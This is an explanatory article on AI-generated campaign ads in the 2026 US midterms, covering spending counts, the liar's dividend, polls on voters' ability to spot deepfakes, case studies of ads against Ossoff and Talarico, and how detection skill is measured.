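# Voters' ability to spot AI campaign ads and the liar's dividend in the 2026 US midterms

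## AI campaign ads in the 2026 midterms

An AI campaign ad is a political ad that uses generative AI to produce some or all of its pictures, video or speech. Candidates, party committees and outside groups ran hundreds of them before the US midterm elections of 3 November 2026. Sponsors had spent almost nothing on such ads in the 2024 election cycle. Most of the 2026 ads had no disclosure label, written or spoken, to tell viewers about the AI.

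Some AI campaign ads contain deepfakes, which are realistic synthetic video, images or audio that show a real person saying or doing something they never said or did. An ad that shows a real speech in front of an AI-generated sunrise is an AI campaign ad but doesn't contain a deepfake. Cheap fakes are misleading media made without AI, by cutting, slowing, staging or mislabelling real material, a practice much older than generative AI.

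The liar's dividend is the benefit a person gains by falsely claiming that real, damaging evidence is fake. Suppose a reporter publishes a genuine recording of a senator taking a bribe. If the senator says it was made with AI, and enough voters believe this or become unsure, the senator benefits. This can work even if nobody makes a deepfake, as long as voters know that deepfakes exist.

### The count and the money

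The main public count of AI campaign ads comes from the Wesleyan Media Project, a Wesleyan University group that tracks political advertising. Its first figures on AI, published on 28 May 2026 in *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* (2026), were 33 ads and $19.7 million in spending. Twenty of the ads had first run since the beginning of April. The list then grew quickly, and the project's *GOP Lead in Senate Spending Narrows* (2026) gave the $137 million total that most later coverage repeats.

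| Count published | Ads found | Spending | Share of ads from Republican or conservative sponsors | Share of ads with a disclosure label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 May 2026 | 33 | $19.7 million | 70% | 48% |
| 4 September 2026 | 164 | just under $80 million | 80% | 31% |
| 15 October 2026 (ads through 11 October) | 220 | over $137 million | 81% | 27% |

Fortune reporter Rogelberg (2026) writes in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* that the Wesleyan project found less than $50,000 in such spending for the whole 2024 cycle. After the election, Deck (2026) reported a higher total in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*, a brief item for the journalism site Nieman Lab. It put spending at $187 million, more than 3,000 times the 2024 level, with 90% of the ads coming from Republican-affiliated groups. Deck credits Loreben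 Tuquero of Poynter, a journalism institute, but does not say who did the counting. The comparison with 2024 is consistent with the Wesleyan figure, since $187 million is about 3,700 times $50,000.

These sums are large for a new technique but small for an American election. The Wesleyan Media Project's *Ad Spending Up Sharply in Senate Races* (2026) reported that total ad spending for the cycle had passed $7 billion by late October, so the October figure for AI ads was about 2% of that total. But the ads ran in 34 states, according to Greenwood's *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (2026), an article in the trade magazine Campaigns & Elections.

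Republicans use AI in campaign ads far more than Democrats by every count. In October, Republican sponsors accounted for 88% of the spending, and Democrats paid for 12% of the ads. Travis Ridout, a political scientist who co-directs the Wesleyan project, told Rogelberg that Republicans take a more favourable view of the technology, and that party leaders' support for it makes their voters more tolerant of such ads. The counts can't be used to test his explanation, but it is consistent with a survey of political consultants that Greenwood describes, in which more Republicans than Democrats reported using AI every day.

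### What the figures measure

The Wesleyan Media Project described its method in September in *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026). The project can list an ad if it carries a disclosure label, if journalists or the ad-tracking firm AdImpact have reported AI in it, or if the project's own coders suspect AI and the team confirms it. For each listed ad, the researchers use AdImpact's estimate of what the sponsor spent on it across broadcast television, internet-connected television and digital outlets.

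This works best on obvious fakes. Michael Franz, another co-director, cited an ad from the Maine governor's race as an easy one to catch. It shows Barack Obama patting a Republican candidate on the back while the candidate holds a pile of cash. A synthetic crowd or a retouched street is much harder to notice, and no federal rule requires sponsors to disclose it. The project therefore describes all its totals as undercounts.

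The method may also explain why the share of labelled ads in the last column of the table fell from 48% in May to 27% in October. In May the project's coders had only just started work, and the researchers were relying mostly on news reports and on searches for the labels themselves, and those searches could find only labelled ads. As the coders worked through the rest of the season's advertising, they would have added more unlabelled ads to the list even if no campaign had become more secretive. The ads still missing from the list are probably mostly unlabelled too, so the true share without a label is probably higher than the 73% in the October count.

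The dollar figure estimates what sponsors paid to run ads containing some AI, and it is a poor measure of how many viewers were deceived. The uses Rogelberg describes range from a substitute for stock footage, such as a handshake, to an ad by Ken Paxton, the Republican candidate for the Senate in Texas, in which a synthetic version of the Democrat James Talarico delivers a fabricated monologue on God and gender. If a group spends $2 million to air an ad with a two-second synthetic handshake, the total includes the full $2 million, just as it would for an entirely fabricated ad. In September the project published a single sum for everything "generated or enhanced" with AI, with no separate figure for deepfakes.

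The total also excludes deceptive videos that campaigns post on their own social media accounts without paying to promote them, however many people watch. The $137 million figure is therefore good evidence that AI became an ordinary tool of paid political advertising within two years, but it would be a poor measure of how much fabricated speech voters saw.

### The wave that did not come in 2024

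Many people expected AI to disrupt the 2024 election. In January 2024, New Hampshire voters received a robocall in which a synthetic copy of President Joe Biden's voice asked them not to vote in the state's primary. Within days, the Federal Communications Commission banned AI-generated voices in robocalls. Sixteen states passed laws on AI in elections, and experts warned of a flood of deepfakes.

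Tuquero (2024), in *'Not the AI election'*, a review for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, found that the expected wave of AI fakes did not arrive in the 2024 election. Falsehoods about vote counting, mail-in ballots and voting machines spread widely that autumn, but mostly as written posts and as video or pictures taken out of context. Foreign operations used actors more often than AI. For example, analysts tied a staged video accusing Kamala Harris of a hit-and-run to a Russian network. The robocall that imitated Joe Biden's voice stood out partly because nobody repeated it. A New Orleans street magician had made the audio in 20 minutes for a dollar, and the political consultant who hired him ended the year facing a $6 million fine and 13 felony charges.

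In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined all 78 instances of AI use that WIRED had collected from the 2024 elections worldwide. They found no intent to deceive in 39 of them, including parody, chatbots that gave wrong answers to sincere questions, and a California candidate with laryngitis who typed his remarks and had a clone of his voice read them to voters. For the other 39, four of which were financial scams, they estimated what it would cost to make something similar without AI by hiring a Photoshop expert, a video editor or a voice actor. No estimate exceeded a few hundred dollars. One video in the database turned out to feature a hired stage actor and no AI.

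Kapoor and Narayanan also cite a News Literacy Project tally in which cheap fakes appeared seven times as often as AI-generated content in the 2024 US election. They attribute this to demand, which they say limits political misinformation far more than supply does. In their view, a crude edit is enough to persuade people when the false claim suits what they already believe, while people on the other side will reject it however polished the video is. They add that generative AI makes false content cheaper to produce but not to distribute.

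Seventy-eight cases are weak support for so broad a conclusion, and the two men acknowledge that the database may have many gaps. Researchers at NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, in *When it Comes to Understanding AI’s Impact on Elections*, describe how such gaps arise. They searched the public ad libraries of Meta and Google for political ads that used AI. The data that researchers could export didn't include the platforms' AI labels, so the team had to scroll through the ads by hand, looking for a small grey line that read "digitally created". They collected 71 examples.

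Daniel Schiff, a policy scholar at Purdue University who helped build a database of political deepfakes, offered a second explanation for their scarcity in 2024. He told Tuquero that precautions by AI companies and state legislatures appeared to have worked. OpenAI, for instance, had barred political campaigns from using its services, and its tools blocked requests for images of real people. If these precautions kept deepfakes scarce, deepfakes should multiply once the precautions weaken and the tools improve. If Kapoor and Narayanan are right about demand, deepfakes may multiply without persuading many more people. The 2026 counts show the growth in volume that both forecasts include, but they don't measure persuasion.

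### What had changed by 2026

AI tools have become more abundant, easier to use and more precise since 2024, Greenwood writes, and campaigns have adopted them. In the consultants' survey, 83% said they used AI for work at least once a week, up from 59% a year earlier. Much of that work involves tasks other than generating ads, such as drafting scripts, analysing data and writing fundraising emails. But Republicans also told Axios in *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026) that AI-generated ads were cheaper and easier to make than traditional commercials, which matters to campaigns with a fixed election date.

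The people using the tools had also changed. In 2026 they were often established political organisations acting in their own names, unlike the senders of cloned-voice robocalls, whom listeners cannot identify. Mike Collins, a Republican running for the Senate in Georgia, released a deepfake of the Democratic senator Jon Ossoff as early as November 2025. The Express Tribune (2026) reported that the National Republican Senatorial Committee, the party's Senate campaign arm, made a deepfake of Talarico reciting social media posts he had written years before. PolitiFact found that both parties were using the technology in the Texas primaries. By June, Axios was describing AI-generated attack ads as "everywhere" in *An explosion of AI deepfakes is redefining American elections* (2026).

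This weakens one of the reassurances from 2024, Kapoor and Narayanan's argument that distribution was the bottleneck. That is true for an anonymous propagandist, but a Senate campaign or party committee has a budget for distribution. The $137 million is in effect what sponsors paid for it.

Sponsors were much less open about using AI than about who they were. Even when an ad was labeled, the label could be hard to see. The committee's Talarico ad had the words "AI-generated" in small type in the lower right-hand corner. In a survey by the foundation of the consultants' association, which Greenwood also reports, 95% of likely voters said it was unacceptable for a campaign to make a video of an opponent saying something they never said, and 84% objected even to a campaign using AI to imitate its own candidate's voice. A March Marist poll, cited in FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming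 more common* (2026), found that 85% of Americans expected AI-generated political content to spread misinformation about the midterms.

Sources disagreed about whether voters could recognise the AI ads they disliked. In April some campaign operatives told Axios that most voters can now tell what is real, and that a campaign trying to fool them risks a backlash. In October the computer scientist Oren Etzioni wrote that most voters could not spot the fakes. Ridout thinks that even voters who know an ad is synthetic can absorb the misinformation in it.

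Ridout also worries about voters who give up, say "I don't know what to believe anymore" and then believe nothing. Nate Persily of Stanford Law School told Axios in *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026) that Americans were already losing faith in the institutions that tell them what is true, and that AI makes this worse. A voter who believes nothing is hard to fool with a deepfake but just as hard to convince with a genuine recording, and the liar's dividend requires that kind of doubt. The questions for 2026 are whether voters can tell synthetic footage from genuine footage and, if they often cannot, whether a politician caught on a genuine recording can escape by calling it fake.

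## The claim that most voters cannot spot the fakes

Nine days before the election, the technology news site GeekWire ran a column by Oren Etzioni, the computer scientist who founded the deepfake detection nonprofit TrueMedia.org. Its headline paired the Wesleyan total of $137 million with the claim that most voters can't spot the fakes. Etzioni (2026), in *Etzioni on AI*, wrote that the AI political ads he had predicted had arrived, and that American campaigns, not foreign operatives, had made them. He argued that any ad showing a person without their consent should carry a plain-language label or stay off the air.

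The spending figure is not evidence of what voters notice. Etzioni's experience is better support, because someone who has run a detection project knows how convincing synthetic video can be. But that experience does not show whether a person half-watching television would take such a video for real.

After the 2024 election, Etzioni said that things were not as bad as feared, and other researchers agreed. Paul Barrett of New York University told Tuquero that generative AI "turned out not to be necessary to mislead voters", and Daniel Schiff saw no massive last-minute campaign to mislead people about polling places. Etzioni's two statements are compatible because the first was about how much harm the fakes had done in 2024, while the 2026 claim is about whether voters can recognise them. Voters may have been just as bad at recognising fakes in 2024, when there were few of them.

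The task has probably also become harder. The American Prospect's *American politics inundated with AI deepfakes* (2026) reports that AI visuals in 2024 had more obvious giveaways, such as hands with too many fingers or short videos shot from a single angle. Voters who learned to look for those signs may now trust a fake because it lacks them.

### What it means to spot a fake

GeekWire illustrated the column with frames from four AI ads that would test viewers in different ways. In one, Peggy Flanagan, Minnesota's lieutenant governor, stands in front of a pile of cash. Many viewers would treat that like a newspaper cartoon and not ask whether it was a real photograph. In another, the Oklahoma Republican Mike Mazzei hugs Hillary Clinton under the words "Clinton Lover". Politicians do hug each other, so a viewer could recognize the insult and still believe the hug happened. A third shows a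 plausible scene of Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York City, walking with Kathy Hochul, the state's governor. The last shows James Talarico with an "AI Generated" label, which GeekWire circled so that readers would notice it.

The claim that most voters "can't spot the fakes" could mean that they don't notice synthetic footage when nobody has warned them about it, or that they can't identify it even when asked to look closely. The first is likely to be true of more people, since few viewers study a 30-second commercial. A voter who misses a fake in ordinary viewing may still identify it when asked to check. For an election, the first meaning matters more, because campaigns don't ask viewers to examine their ads.

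### What voters say about themselves

CBS interviewed voters who said they could not spot the fakes. Such interviews show that some people have this difficulty, but not how common it is. Reporters don't choose interviewees at random, and someone who says "I can't tell anymore" is more likely to make the broadcast than someone who seems indifferent.

*Scripps News poll* (Rafferty, 2026), published on 14 October, reports on a survey about AI ads in the campaign by Scripps News and the polling company Talker Research. The headline on the Scripps News site gives the share of voters who said AI ads had fooled them as 40%, while the headline on the copy at KSHB, a Scripps television station in Kansas City, gives it as 43%. The KSHB copy is a little over an hour later, and its web address still contains the number 40, so an editor probably changed the figure after publication. That makes 43% the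 better figure to use, though the difference matters little because a poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about three percentage points.

The wording matters more. The headline uses "fooled", but the summary of the story uses "confused or even fooled". A confused viewer suspected something but couldn't settle it, which is closer to spotting a fake than to believing it. If the 43% includes confused viewers, the share who believed a fake is smaller. Michael Traugott, of the University of Michigan's Center for Political Studies, advises readers to check who conducted a poll, who paid for it, and whom the pollsters interviewed, when and how. He also trusts a pattern across many good polls over any single surprising number.

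Even taken at face value, 43% is less than half, so it doesn't support a claim about "most voters". It also doesn't measure how well voters spot fakes. Someone who says an AI ad fooled them is reporting that it happened at least once, which depends on how many fakes they saw as well as on their skill. A voter in a state with more AI ads can therefore be better at spotting them and still be more likely to have been fooled. For example, a viewer who catches nine fakes out of ten and sees ten during the campaign has a 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, chance of being fooled at least once. A viewer who catches only half but sees a single fake has a 50% chance.

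The Pew Research Center asked about ability more directly. In its September 2025 study, cited in Capital News Service's *Experts warn of future campaigns made fake thanks to AI* (2026), more than half of Americans said they were not confident that they could detect AI-generated content. This majority finding is the closest of the three pieces of self-report to Etzioni's claim. But Pew asked about AI content in general, including essays and product photos, before most of the midterm ads existed. It also measured confidence, which can be too low or too high. Viewers who doubt their ability may get the right answer by looking the ad up, which viewers who are sure they can always tell have no reason to do.

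### Why counting the fooled by asking them fails

People can report that a fake fooled them only if they later learned it was fake. CBS News' *Georgia Rep. Mike Collins' campaign uses AI-generated deepfake of Senator Jon Ossoff* describes an ad in which the synthetic senator mocks farmers and defends a government shutdown. A voter who took this for real footage and missed the news coverage would sincerely tell a pollster that no AI ad had fooled her.

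The size of that group depends heavily on how well journalists and fact-checkers inform the public about fakes. Suppose 1,000 voters in each of two states see the same deepfake, and 700 in each state believe it. In the first state, local television exposes the video and 400 of the 700 learn that it was fake. In the second, nobody exposes it and only 20 find out. If all the voters answered a poll honestly, 40% in the first state and 2% in the second would say the ad had fooled them, although both groups were equally bad at spotting it.

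Many voters are likely to miss such corrections. The Associated Press and the research organisation NORC surveyed 1,036 adults between 29 July and 10 August 2026. According to AP-NORC's *State of the facts 2026* (2026), nearly two-thirds said they had tuned out political news because of fatigue or overload, and only 41% said they followed elections and politics very or extremely closely. People who avoid the news can still see the ads, which run during football games and before online videos. If they miss the corrections, the Scripps figure would be lower than the true number of people who believed a fake.

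Other errors raise the share of voters who say AI has fooled them. A voter may believe a genuine recording, later hear the candidate's supporters call it AI, and wrongly conclude that AI fooled him. Another may have seen a fake made without AI and blamed AI because it was in the news. In a poll, both would give the same answer as someone who believed a deepfake.

A 2024 poll suggests that these errors can be large. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an AI policy group, commissioned Morning Consult to survey 2,001 registered voters from 16 to 19 October. In the group's write-up, *Polling shows most voters say they've been exposed to AI misinformation*, MacKenzie reported that 55% said they had seen AI misinformation during the presidential election, including majorities of Democrats, Republicans and independents. Yet the expected wave of AI fakes did not arrive that year.

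The 55% figure is possible. News programmes showed a handful of famous fakes, including the images of Taylor Swift fans that Donald Trump shared, to millions of people who would not otherwise have seen them. A voter who saw the images in a report debunking them could fairly say yes. But some of the 55% were probably thinking of ordinary falsehoods, or of genuine footage that they disliked. The pollster can't separate these groups without knowing what the respondents saw. The Scripps poll has the same weakness, and with far more AI ads on the air in 2026, it is even harder to guess how many of its respondents had seen actual fakes.

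The election results don't show whether voters saw through the ads. Talarico, one of the most deepfaked candidates of the year, won his Senate race in Texas. In *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, Javaid (2026) reported for NPR that Republican strategists said, after heavy losses, that campaigns were still learning how to use AI. But a Texan could have believed every word of the synthetic Talarico and still voted for him because of grocery prices, or spotted the fake at once and voted for Paxton.

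### What self-reports can show

Self-reports are good evidence of how sure people feel, though poor evidence of their skill. Most Americans told Pew that they lacked confidence, and a year later AP-NORC found that many adults struggle to work out what is true, including about the midterms. About half said that campaign messages are rarely or never based on facts (53% for Republican messages and 47% for Democratic ones). Different pollsters asked different questions and got similar answers, the kind of pattern Traugott recommends trusting.

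A voter who assumes that every political ad is fake may also look good at spotting fakes in a poll, although she would reject a genuine recording too. The voters who say "I can't tell" are admitting that they are unsure about real footage as well, even though the pollsters and reporters asked them only about fakes.

To measure skill, researchers have to show people a mix of fake and real videos and compare their answers with the truth. Some researchers have measured how credible people find each kind. In a Utah Valley University study, people rated deepfakes at least as credible as real videos, according to KSL's *AI deepfake media can sway public opinion as effectively as real media*. Such results support Etzioni's claim better than anything voters have said about themselves.

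## How the ads combined real words with synthetic video

Many of the 2026 ads combined real and fake material. Campaigns had synthetic versions of candidates read real quotations, reworded some of the quotations and wrote new lines. Four ads against two Democratic Senate candidates, Jon Ossoff of Georgia and James Talarico of Texas, show how much the mix varied.

### Ossoff and the farmers

In Mike Collins's November 2025 video, a synthetic Ossoff says he has just voted to keep the government shut down. He adds that people say this would hurt farmers, but he wouldn't know because "I've only seen a farm on Instagram".

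In its statement for Reuters' *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns* (2026), Collins's campaign did not claim that Ossoff had said this. A spokesperson instead promised new tactics that "pierce through lopsided legacy media coverage". Ossoff's campaign declined to comment on the ad, but days after it ran, the campaign told the Atlanta Journal-Constitution that it would not use deepfakes to fabricate an opponent's words.

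A viewer can check the claim about the vote, because the Senate publishes how each member votes. The joke about farms is harder to check, because there is no record of what a senator has not said. At best, a viewer can search for the line and find that it comes from the ad.

Some sponsors made synthetic clips harder to spot by mixing them with real footage. In February 2026 the Republican committee of Loudoun County, Virginia, took video of Governor Abigail Spanberger's response to the State of the Union address and added synthetic clips of her, including one where she seems to promise "free stuff for illegals". Someone who recognises the real speech may trust the synthetic clips too.

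### Talarico's old posts

In an 85-second ad dated 11 March 2026, the National Republican Senatorial Committee (NRSC) showed a synthetic Talarico facing the camera and reading social media posts that the real Talarico wrote, most of them in 2021. The NRSC's published transcript includes a post calling radicalised white men the country's greatest domestic terrorist threat, another about adding pronouns to his office's business cards, and one recalling a Planned Parenthood march he attended as a teenager. In the ad, a second voice repeats phrases such as "white men".

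Between the posts, the synthetic Talarico praises them, saying "So true, so true," "Oh I love this one too!" and "Should have been a preacher." Dale's CNN report, *Republicans release AI deepfake of James Talarico as phony videos proliferate*, found no evidence that Talarico had made these comments.

These additions make the candidate seem to endorse his old posts again. A post from 2021 is evidence of what he thought then, but the video shows him reading it aloud with delight in the middle of a Senate campaign. The real Talarico was more guarded. The Texas Tribune reported that he had told the New York Times after his March primary that he still held the principles behind the remarks but "probably would have said them differently".

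The NRSC also changed the order of the posts. Talarico wrote the one about radicalised white men after three mass shootings targeting Black, Latino and Asian Americans. His next post linked to an article about a Homeland Security report from Donald Trump's first term, which found white supremacist extremists were the deadliest domestic terror threat. In the same thread he wrote that he, as a white man, was "susceptible to the same radicalization". The ad puts two posts about transgender Texans between his remarks on radicalisation. A viewer who hears "the same radicalization" soon after a line about God being nonbinary could easily lose track of what the phrase refers to, even though Talarico wrote both lines.

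Hany Farid, a digital forensics specialist at the University of California, Berkeley, told Dale that the face and voice were very good and called the video "hyper-realistic". He noticed a slight mismatch between sound and picture, but he did not think most people would immediately know the video was fake. That is his prediction rather than a result from testing viewers. The Bulwark's *How to Counter the GOP's AI Psyops* describes how the posts appear on screen in front of the synthetic Talarico's mouth. This makes the mismatch harder to spot, because a viewer would look for it there.

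A small "AI GENERATED" label appears in the ad for about three seconds, then a smaller, fainter version stays up for more than a minute while the synthetic Talarico speaks. The larger label returns for the last five seconds. A narrator also calls the performance a "dramatic reading" at the start and end. Farid missed the label when he first watched the ad. Robert Weissman, co-president of the advocacy group Public Citizen, called the label "all but invisible" in the group's *Talarico Deepfake Proves Urgent Need for Federal AI Protections*.

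Even a viewer who read the label would learn only that AI had generated something. To find out what, they would have to look up the original posts, notice that the praise is missing from them, and read the rest of the thread.

### A song few people would take literally

In June a conservative nonprofit, Citizens for Sanity, released a 15-second ad in which a synthetic Talarico wears a dress like Julie Andrews's in *The Sound of Music* and sings a version of "My Favorite Things" about transgender children. According to the Washington Examiner's *AI deepfake ads invade midterm election campaigns* (2026), the group paid six figures for the ad campaign. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reported that nothing in the ad indicated that it was AI-generated.

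Few viewers probably needed a label to tell that Talarico, a Senate candidate, had not recorded this song, but they might believe that he holds the position it expresses. In the lyrics, he lists "changing the gender of all your offspring" among his favourite things. Tuquero (2026), in *AI ads skewed Talarico's words and positions*, called this inaccurate, because Talarico had said in an 8 June interview that he opposed gender reassignment surgery for minors.

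The group posted six AI ads about Talarico over several days, and they appeared on Facebook users' screens roughly 1.4 million times. In one, he sweeps a spot by a border fence and rolls out a mat reading "Everybody is welcome" as men with tattoos and guns cheer. The real Talarico had said the border should have a welcome mat and "a lock on the door".

The ads may also make viewers dislike Talarico even if they believe nothing in them. Cailin O'Connor, a philosopher at the University of California, Irvine, told Axios that seeing a public figure do something bad can leave people with negative feelings even when they know the video is synthetic.

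### A sermon Talarico never gave

Ken Paxton's September ad, "King James", is the hardest of the four to judge. A synthetic Talarico recites what sounds like a rewritten Book of Genesis, then makes some remarks about himself and the country. A narrator says Talarico is wrong for Texas, and Paxton appears at the end to approve the message.

*Paxton's AI-Heavy Ad Leaves Out Context of Talarico Remarks About Christianity* (Gore, 2026), a FactCheck.org review, found that Paxton's ad repeats several statements Talarico really made but leaves out the context of some. Axios reported that the ad also alters some of the wording. The changes are easiest to see when the ad's script is compared with the original remarks. Blaze Media's *Ken Paxton finally hits back* (2026) prints much of the script, The Texas Tribune gives the history of Talarico's remarks about God and biological sex, and The Washington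 Times (2026) traces the one about Christianity.

| What Talarico said | Where he said it | Line in Paxton's ad |
|---|---|---|
| "God is nonbinary" | A 2021 speech in the Texas House against a bill on transgender pupils in school sports | "In the beginning, God was nonbinary" |
| There are more than two biological sexes: "in fact, there are six" | An April 2021 committee debate, in a question about intersex children | "And God said, 'Let there be six genders.'" |
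| He was "a Christian who hates Christianity" | A March 2021 podcast | "I always think of myself as a Christian who hates Christianity" |

The line about six genders departs furthest from its source. Talarico was asking the author of a school sports bill how it would treat children born without typical sex traits, and he listed the chromosomal variations he meant. The ad replaces "sexes" with "genders", which many people use for identity, and turns a claim about biology into a religious doctrine. Talarico had also restated his view months before the ad appeared, telling CBS, "I know there are two sexes, men and women", and adding that a very small percentage of people have chromosomal abnormalities, according to The Daily Signal's *Talarico Distances Himself From 'Cringey' Comments Ahead of Midterms*.

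The other two lines are closer to what Talarico said, but the ad omits his explanations. He has said he meant that God is "beyond gender". He called himself a Christian who hates Christianity while explaining that he kept returning to the faith because he found Jesus's teachings more radical than any political or economic philosophy. That account comes from the fact-checking site Snopes, as cited in The Advocate's *Ken Paxton's new anti-trans attack on James Talarico is literally fake* (2026).

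### Three judgments

When people talk about "spotting a fake", they run together three separate judgments:

- whether the footage is synthetic
- whether the person said the words
- whether the ad misrepresents the person's view

Suppose three Texans watch Paxton's ad. Ana realises that the footage is synthetic and wrongly concludes that Paxton's campaign invented the words too, when Talarico did say that God is nonbinary. Ben mistakes the ad for a real sermon, but he learns from it that Talarico called God nonbinary, which is true. Carla knows the footage is synthetic, looks up the nonbinary remark and finds that it is real. She therefore trusts the rest of the script and wrongly concludes that Talarico believes God created six genders.

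If a researcher asked only whether the video was fake, Ana and Carla would answer correctly and Ben would not. But Ana has dismissed a real statement, which is the mistake a politician hopes voters will make when he calls a genuine recording fake. Carla did what media literacy courses recommend and still ended up with a false belief, because she checked only one of the ad's several sentences.

Ads can also mislead without synthetic footage. Another ad against Talarico used his real words from a January debate, where he said there should be "a giant welcome mat out front" at the southern border, but PolitiFact reported that the ad cut him off before "and a lock on the door". The Dallas Observer found a similar cut in an ad that shows him saying "I love the trans children". In 2023, an interviewer had asked him what he loved apart from family and friends, and he named the transgender children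 who had come to the state capitol the day before to "advocate for their humanity".

These edits are cheap fakes. The footage is real and Talarico spoke the words, but a viewer could still be badly wrong about his border policy. Citizens for Sanity used AI to make the same cut, giving its synthetic Talarico a welcome mat and no lock. Both versions leave out the half of his sentence about the lock, so a viewer who could detect AI perfectly would be protected only from the synthetic one.

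### "His own words" and satire

A person familiar with the NRSC's thinking defended its ad, telling Dale that the committee had taken "Talarico's real words" and used a modern tool to visualise them. The person had no comment on the lines Talarico never spoke. The conservative host Pat Gray similarly defended Paxton's ad on a Blaze Media show, saying that Talarico had said all of those things, "Just not right after each other".

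This defence has some force for the posts themselves. Campaigns have long printed an opponent's embarrassing quotations on screen or had a narrator read them, and an accurate quotation is fair material for an attack ad. Farid objects that seeing the candidate read the posts "lands differently" and can reasonably be considered deceptive. If showing him reading them made no difference, the NRSC would have had little reason to create a synthetic Talarico, except perhaps to get attention. Dale notes that news coverage and outrage over a deepfake also spread its message.

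The defence is much weaker for Paxton's ad, because his campaign changed the words. The Advocate asked the campaign why it had not used real video of Talarico and got no answer. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told Axios that Paxton would probably have done better "just letting the quotes speak for themselves", since voters on both left and right distrust AI.

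Other sponsors call their ads satire. During the Republican primary, an ad from Paxton's campaign showed Senator John Cornyn dancing with the Democrat Jasmine Crockett, and small text at the end described some of the footage as "satire that does not represent real events". In Kentucky, an ad depicted a romance between Representative Thomas Massie and two Democratic congresswomen. It opened with a notice that it was satirical and made with AI, though some of its footage of the three dining and laughing looked realistic. When New York Democrats asked election officials to investigate a Republican campaign for governor over allegedly missing labels, the Republican also said the ad was satire. Many states have looser rules for content that is clearly satirical, so the claim can matter legally.

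Calling an ad satire is a good defense against the complaint that its footage tricked people, since hardly anyone would think Cornyn had really gone dancing with Crockett. But satire exaggerates something the audience is supposed to accept as true, and that claim can be false. Viewers of the Citizens for Sanity song could get the joke and still conclude that Talarico supports surgery for children.

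The two defences also conflict, because a sponsor who says "these are his own words" wants viewers to believe the ad, while one who says "satire" relies on them not to take it literally. Paxton's ad would need the first defence for "God was nonbinary" and the second for "Let there be six genders", but the performance includes no cue for viewers to distinguish the real quote from the satire.

### How the targets replied

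Talarico's spokesperson, JT Ennis, told Tuquero that Paxton and special interests were "distorting James Talarico's likeness with AI" because they could not rely on facts. In October Talarico answered the claims in his own ad, which Shuham (2026) described in the Washington Post article *AI ad mocks Talarico as Bible-defacing radical. Dems bet it will backfire*. He walks through a warehouse of television sets playing the attacks and says, "No, I don't support sex change surgeries for kids." He adds that he doesn't need AI because "the truth about Ken Paxton is bad enough".

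This reply addresses the misrepresentation directly. If Talarico had said only that the videos were fake, reporters could have pointed out that some of the quotations were real. But he had to repeat the accusation to deny it, and spend his own advertising money doing so.

Walker (2026), in *Dem Candidate Sends "Cease and Desist" Order to Republican Over Deepfake Ads*, reported for the news site Truthout that Rebecca Cooke, a Democrat running for the House in western Wisconsin, had sent a cease-and-desist letter to her opponent, Representative Derrick Van Orden, around the end of September. Such a letter is a formal demand to stop and isn't binding unless a court backs it.

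Cooke accused Van Orden of using AI "to put words in my mouth". In one scene that Walker describes, though, the damaging words come from a synthetic Joe Biden, who tells Cooke that he plans to "take advantage of as much corruption as possible". The ad invents a meeting and makes her look complicit, which a fact-checker would miss by asking only whether she had said the words.

Cooke's lawyers, from the Elias Law Group, acknowledged that Wisconsin's law on political deepfakes "does not apply to federal candidates" and accused Van Orden of violating its spirit, which is a weak legal threat. Cooke also called the videos defamatory, but defamation cases are hard for candidates to win in American courts. She would generally have to prove that Van Orden knew the ads conveyed something false, or recklessly ignored that risk, and that viewers would take the ads as stating facts. He could dispute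 the last point by calling the ads parody.

### Why extra fingers no longer give ads away

The obvious giveaways of 2024 are now rarer, so viewers have to look for subtler signs. In *The age of artificial intelligence political ads is upon us*, Tiffany Hsu, who covers disinformation for the New York Times, listed several for her colleague Glueck. AI images can look unnaturally smooth and centred. Each eye may show a different reflection, the blinking or hairline may look odd, and background objects may break the laws of physics. In a video of a supposed explosion in Bahrain, cars on the road blended into one another.

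Hsu added that clever prompting can avoid many of these signs, and that she finds it increasingly hard to score well on her newspaper's quizzes. Extra fingers were software errors, and developers have had two years to reduce them. A campaign can also generate a clip several times, discard the takes with visible mistakes and air the best one.

As visible mistakes become rarer in synthetic video, their absence becomes weaker evidence that a clip is genuine. Suppose that half the clips someone sees are synthetic and that genuine clips never contain a visible mistake. If 80% of the synthetic clips have one, a clip without a mistake has a 17% chance of being synthetic (0.10 ÷ 0.60). If only 10% have one, that chance rises to 47% (0.45 ÷ 0.95), close to the 50% chance before the viewer checks for mistakes.

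Genuine footage can also look wrong. Phone cameras smooth skin, and sound and picture are often out of sync in streamed video, so the mismatch Farid noticed in the NRSC ad would not by itself prove that a clip was synthetic. A viewer who spotted a visual mistake in Paxton's ad would still have to look up what Talarico told the Texas House in 2021, because the mistake is evidence only about the footage, not about the words.

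## How well people detect synthetic video when tested

People asked to tell synthetic clips from genuine ones usually do better than chance, but often not by much. They notice far fewer fakes when nobody has told them to look.

### How researchers score the answers

A viewer can mistake a fake for a genuine recording or a genuine recording for a fake, so researchers need two numbers. The hit rate is the share of fakes that the viewer calls fake, and the false alarm rate is the share of genuine recordings that the viewer calls fake. A hit rate means little by itself, because someone who calls every clip fake has a rate of 100% on both measures.

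Psychologists combine the two rates into a measure called sensitivity, or d' (pronounced "d prime"), which captures how well a viewer separates fakes from genuine clips:

d' = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

The function z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. It turns 50% into 0, 84% into about 1 and 16% into about −1. A viewer who catches 84% of fakes and wrongly rejects 16% of genuine clips therefore has a d' of about 2, which is very good. A viewer who answers "fake" equally often for fake and genuine clips has a d' of 0, whether that is a tenth of the time or nearly always.

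Her general readiness to answer "fake" or "real" when unsure is her response bias. It can change while her d' stays the same.

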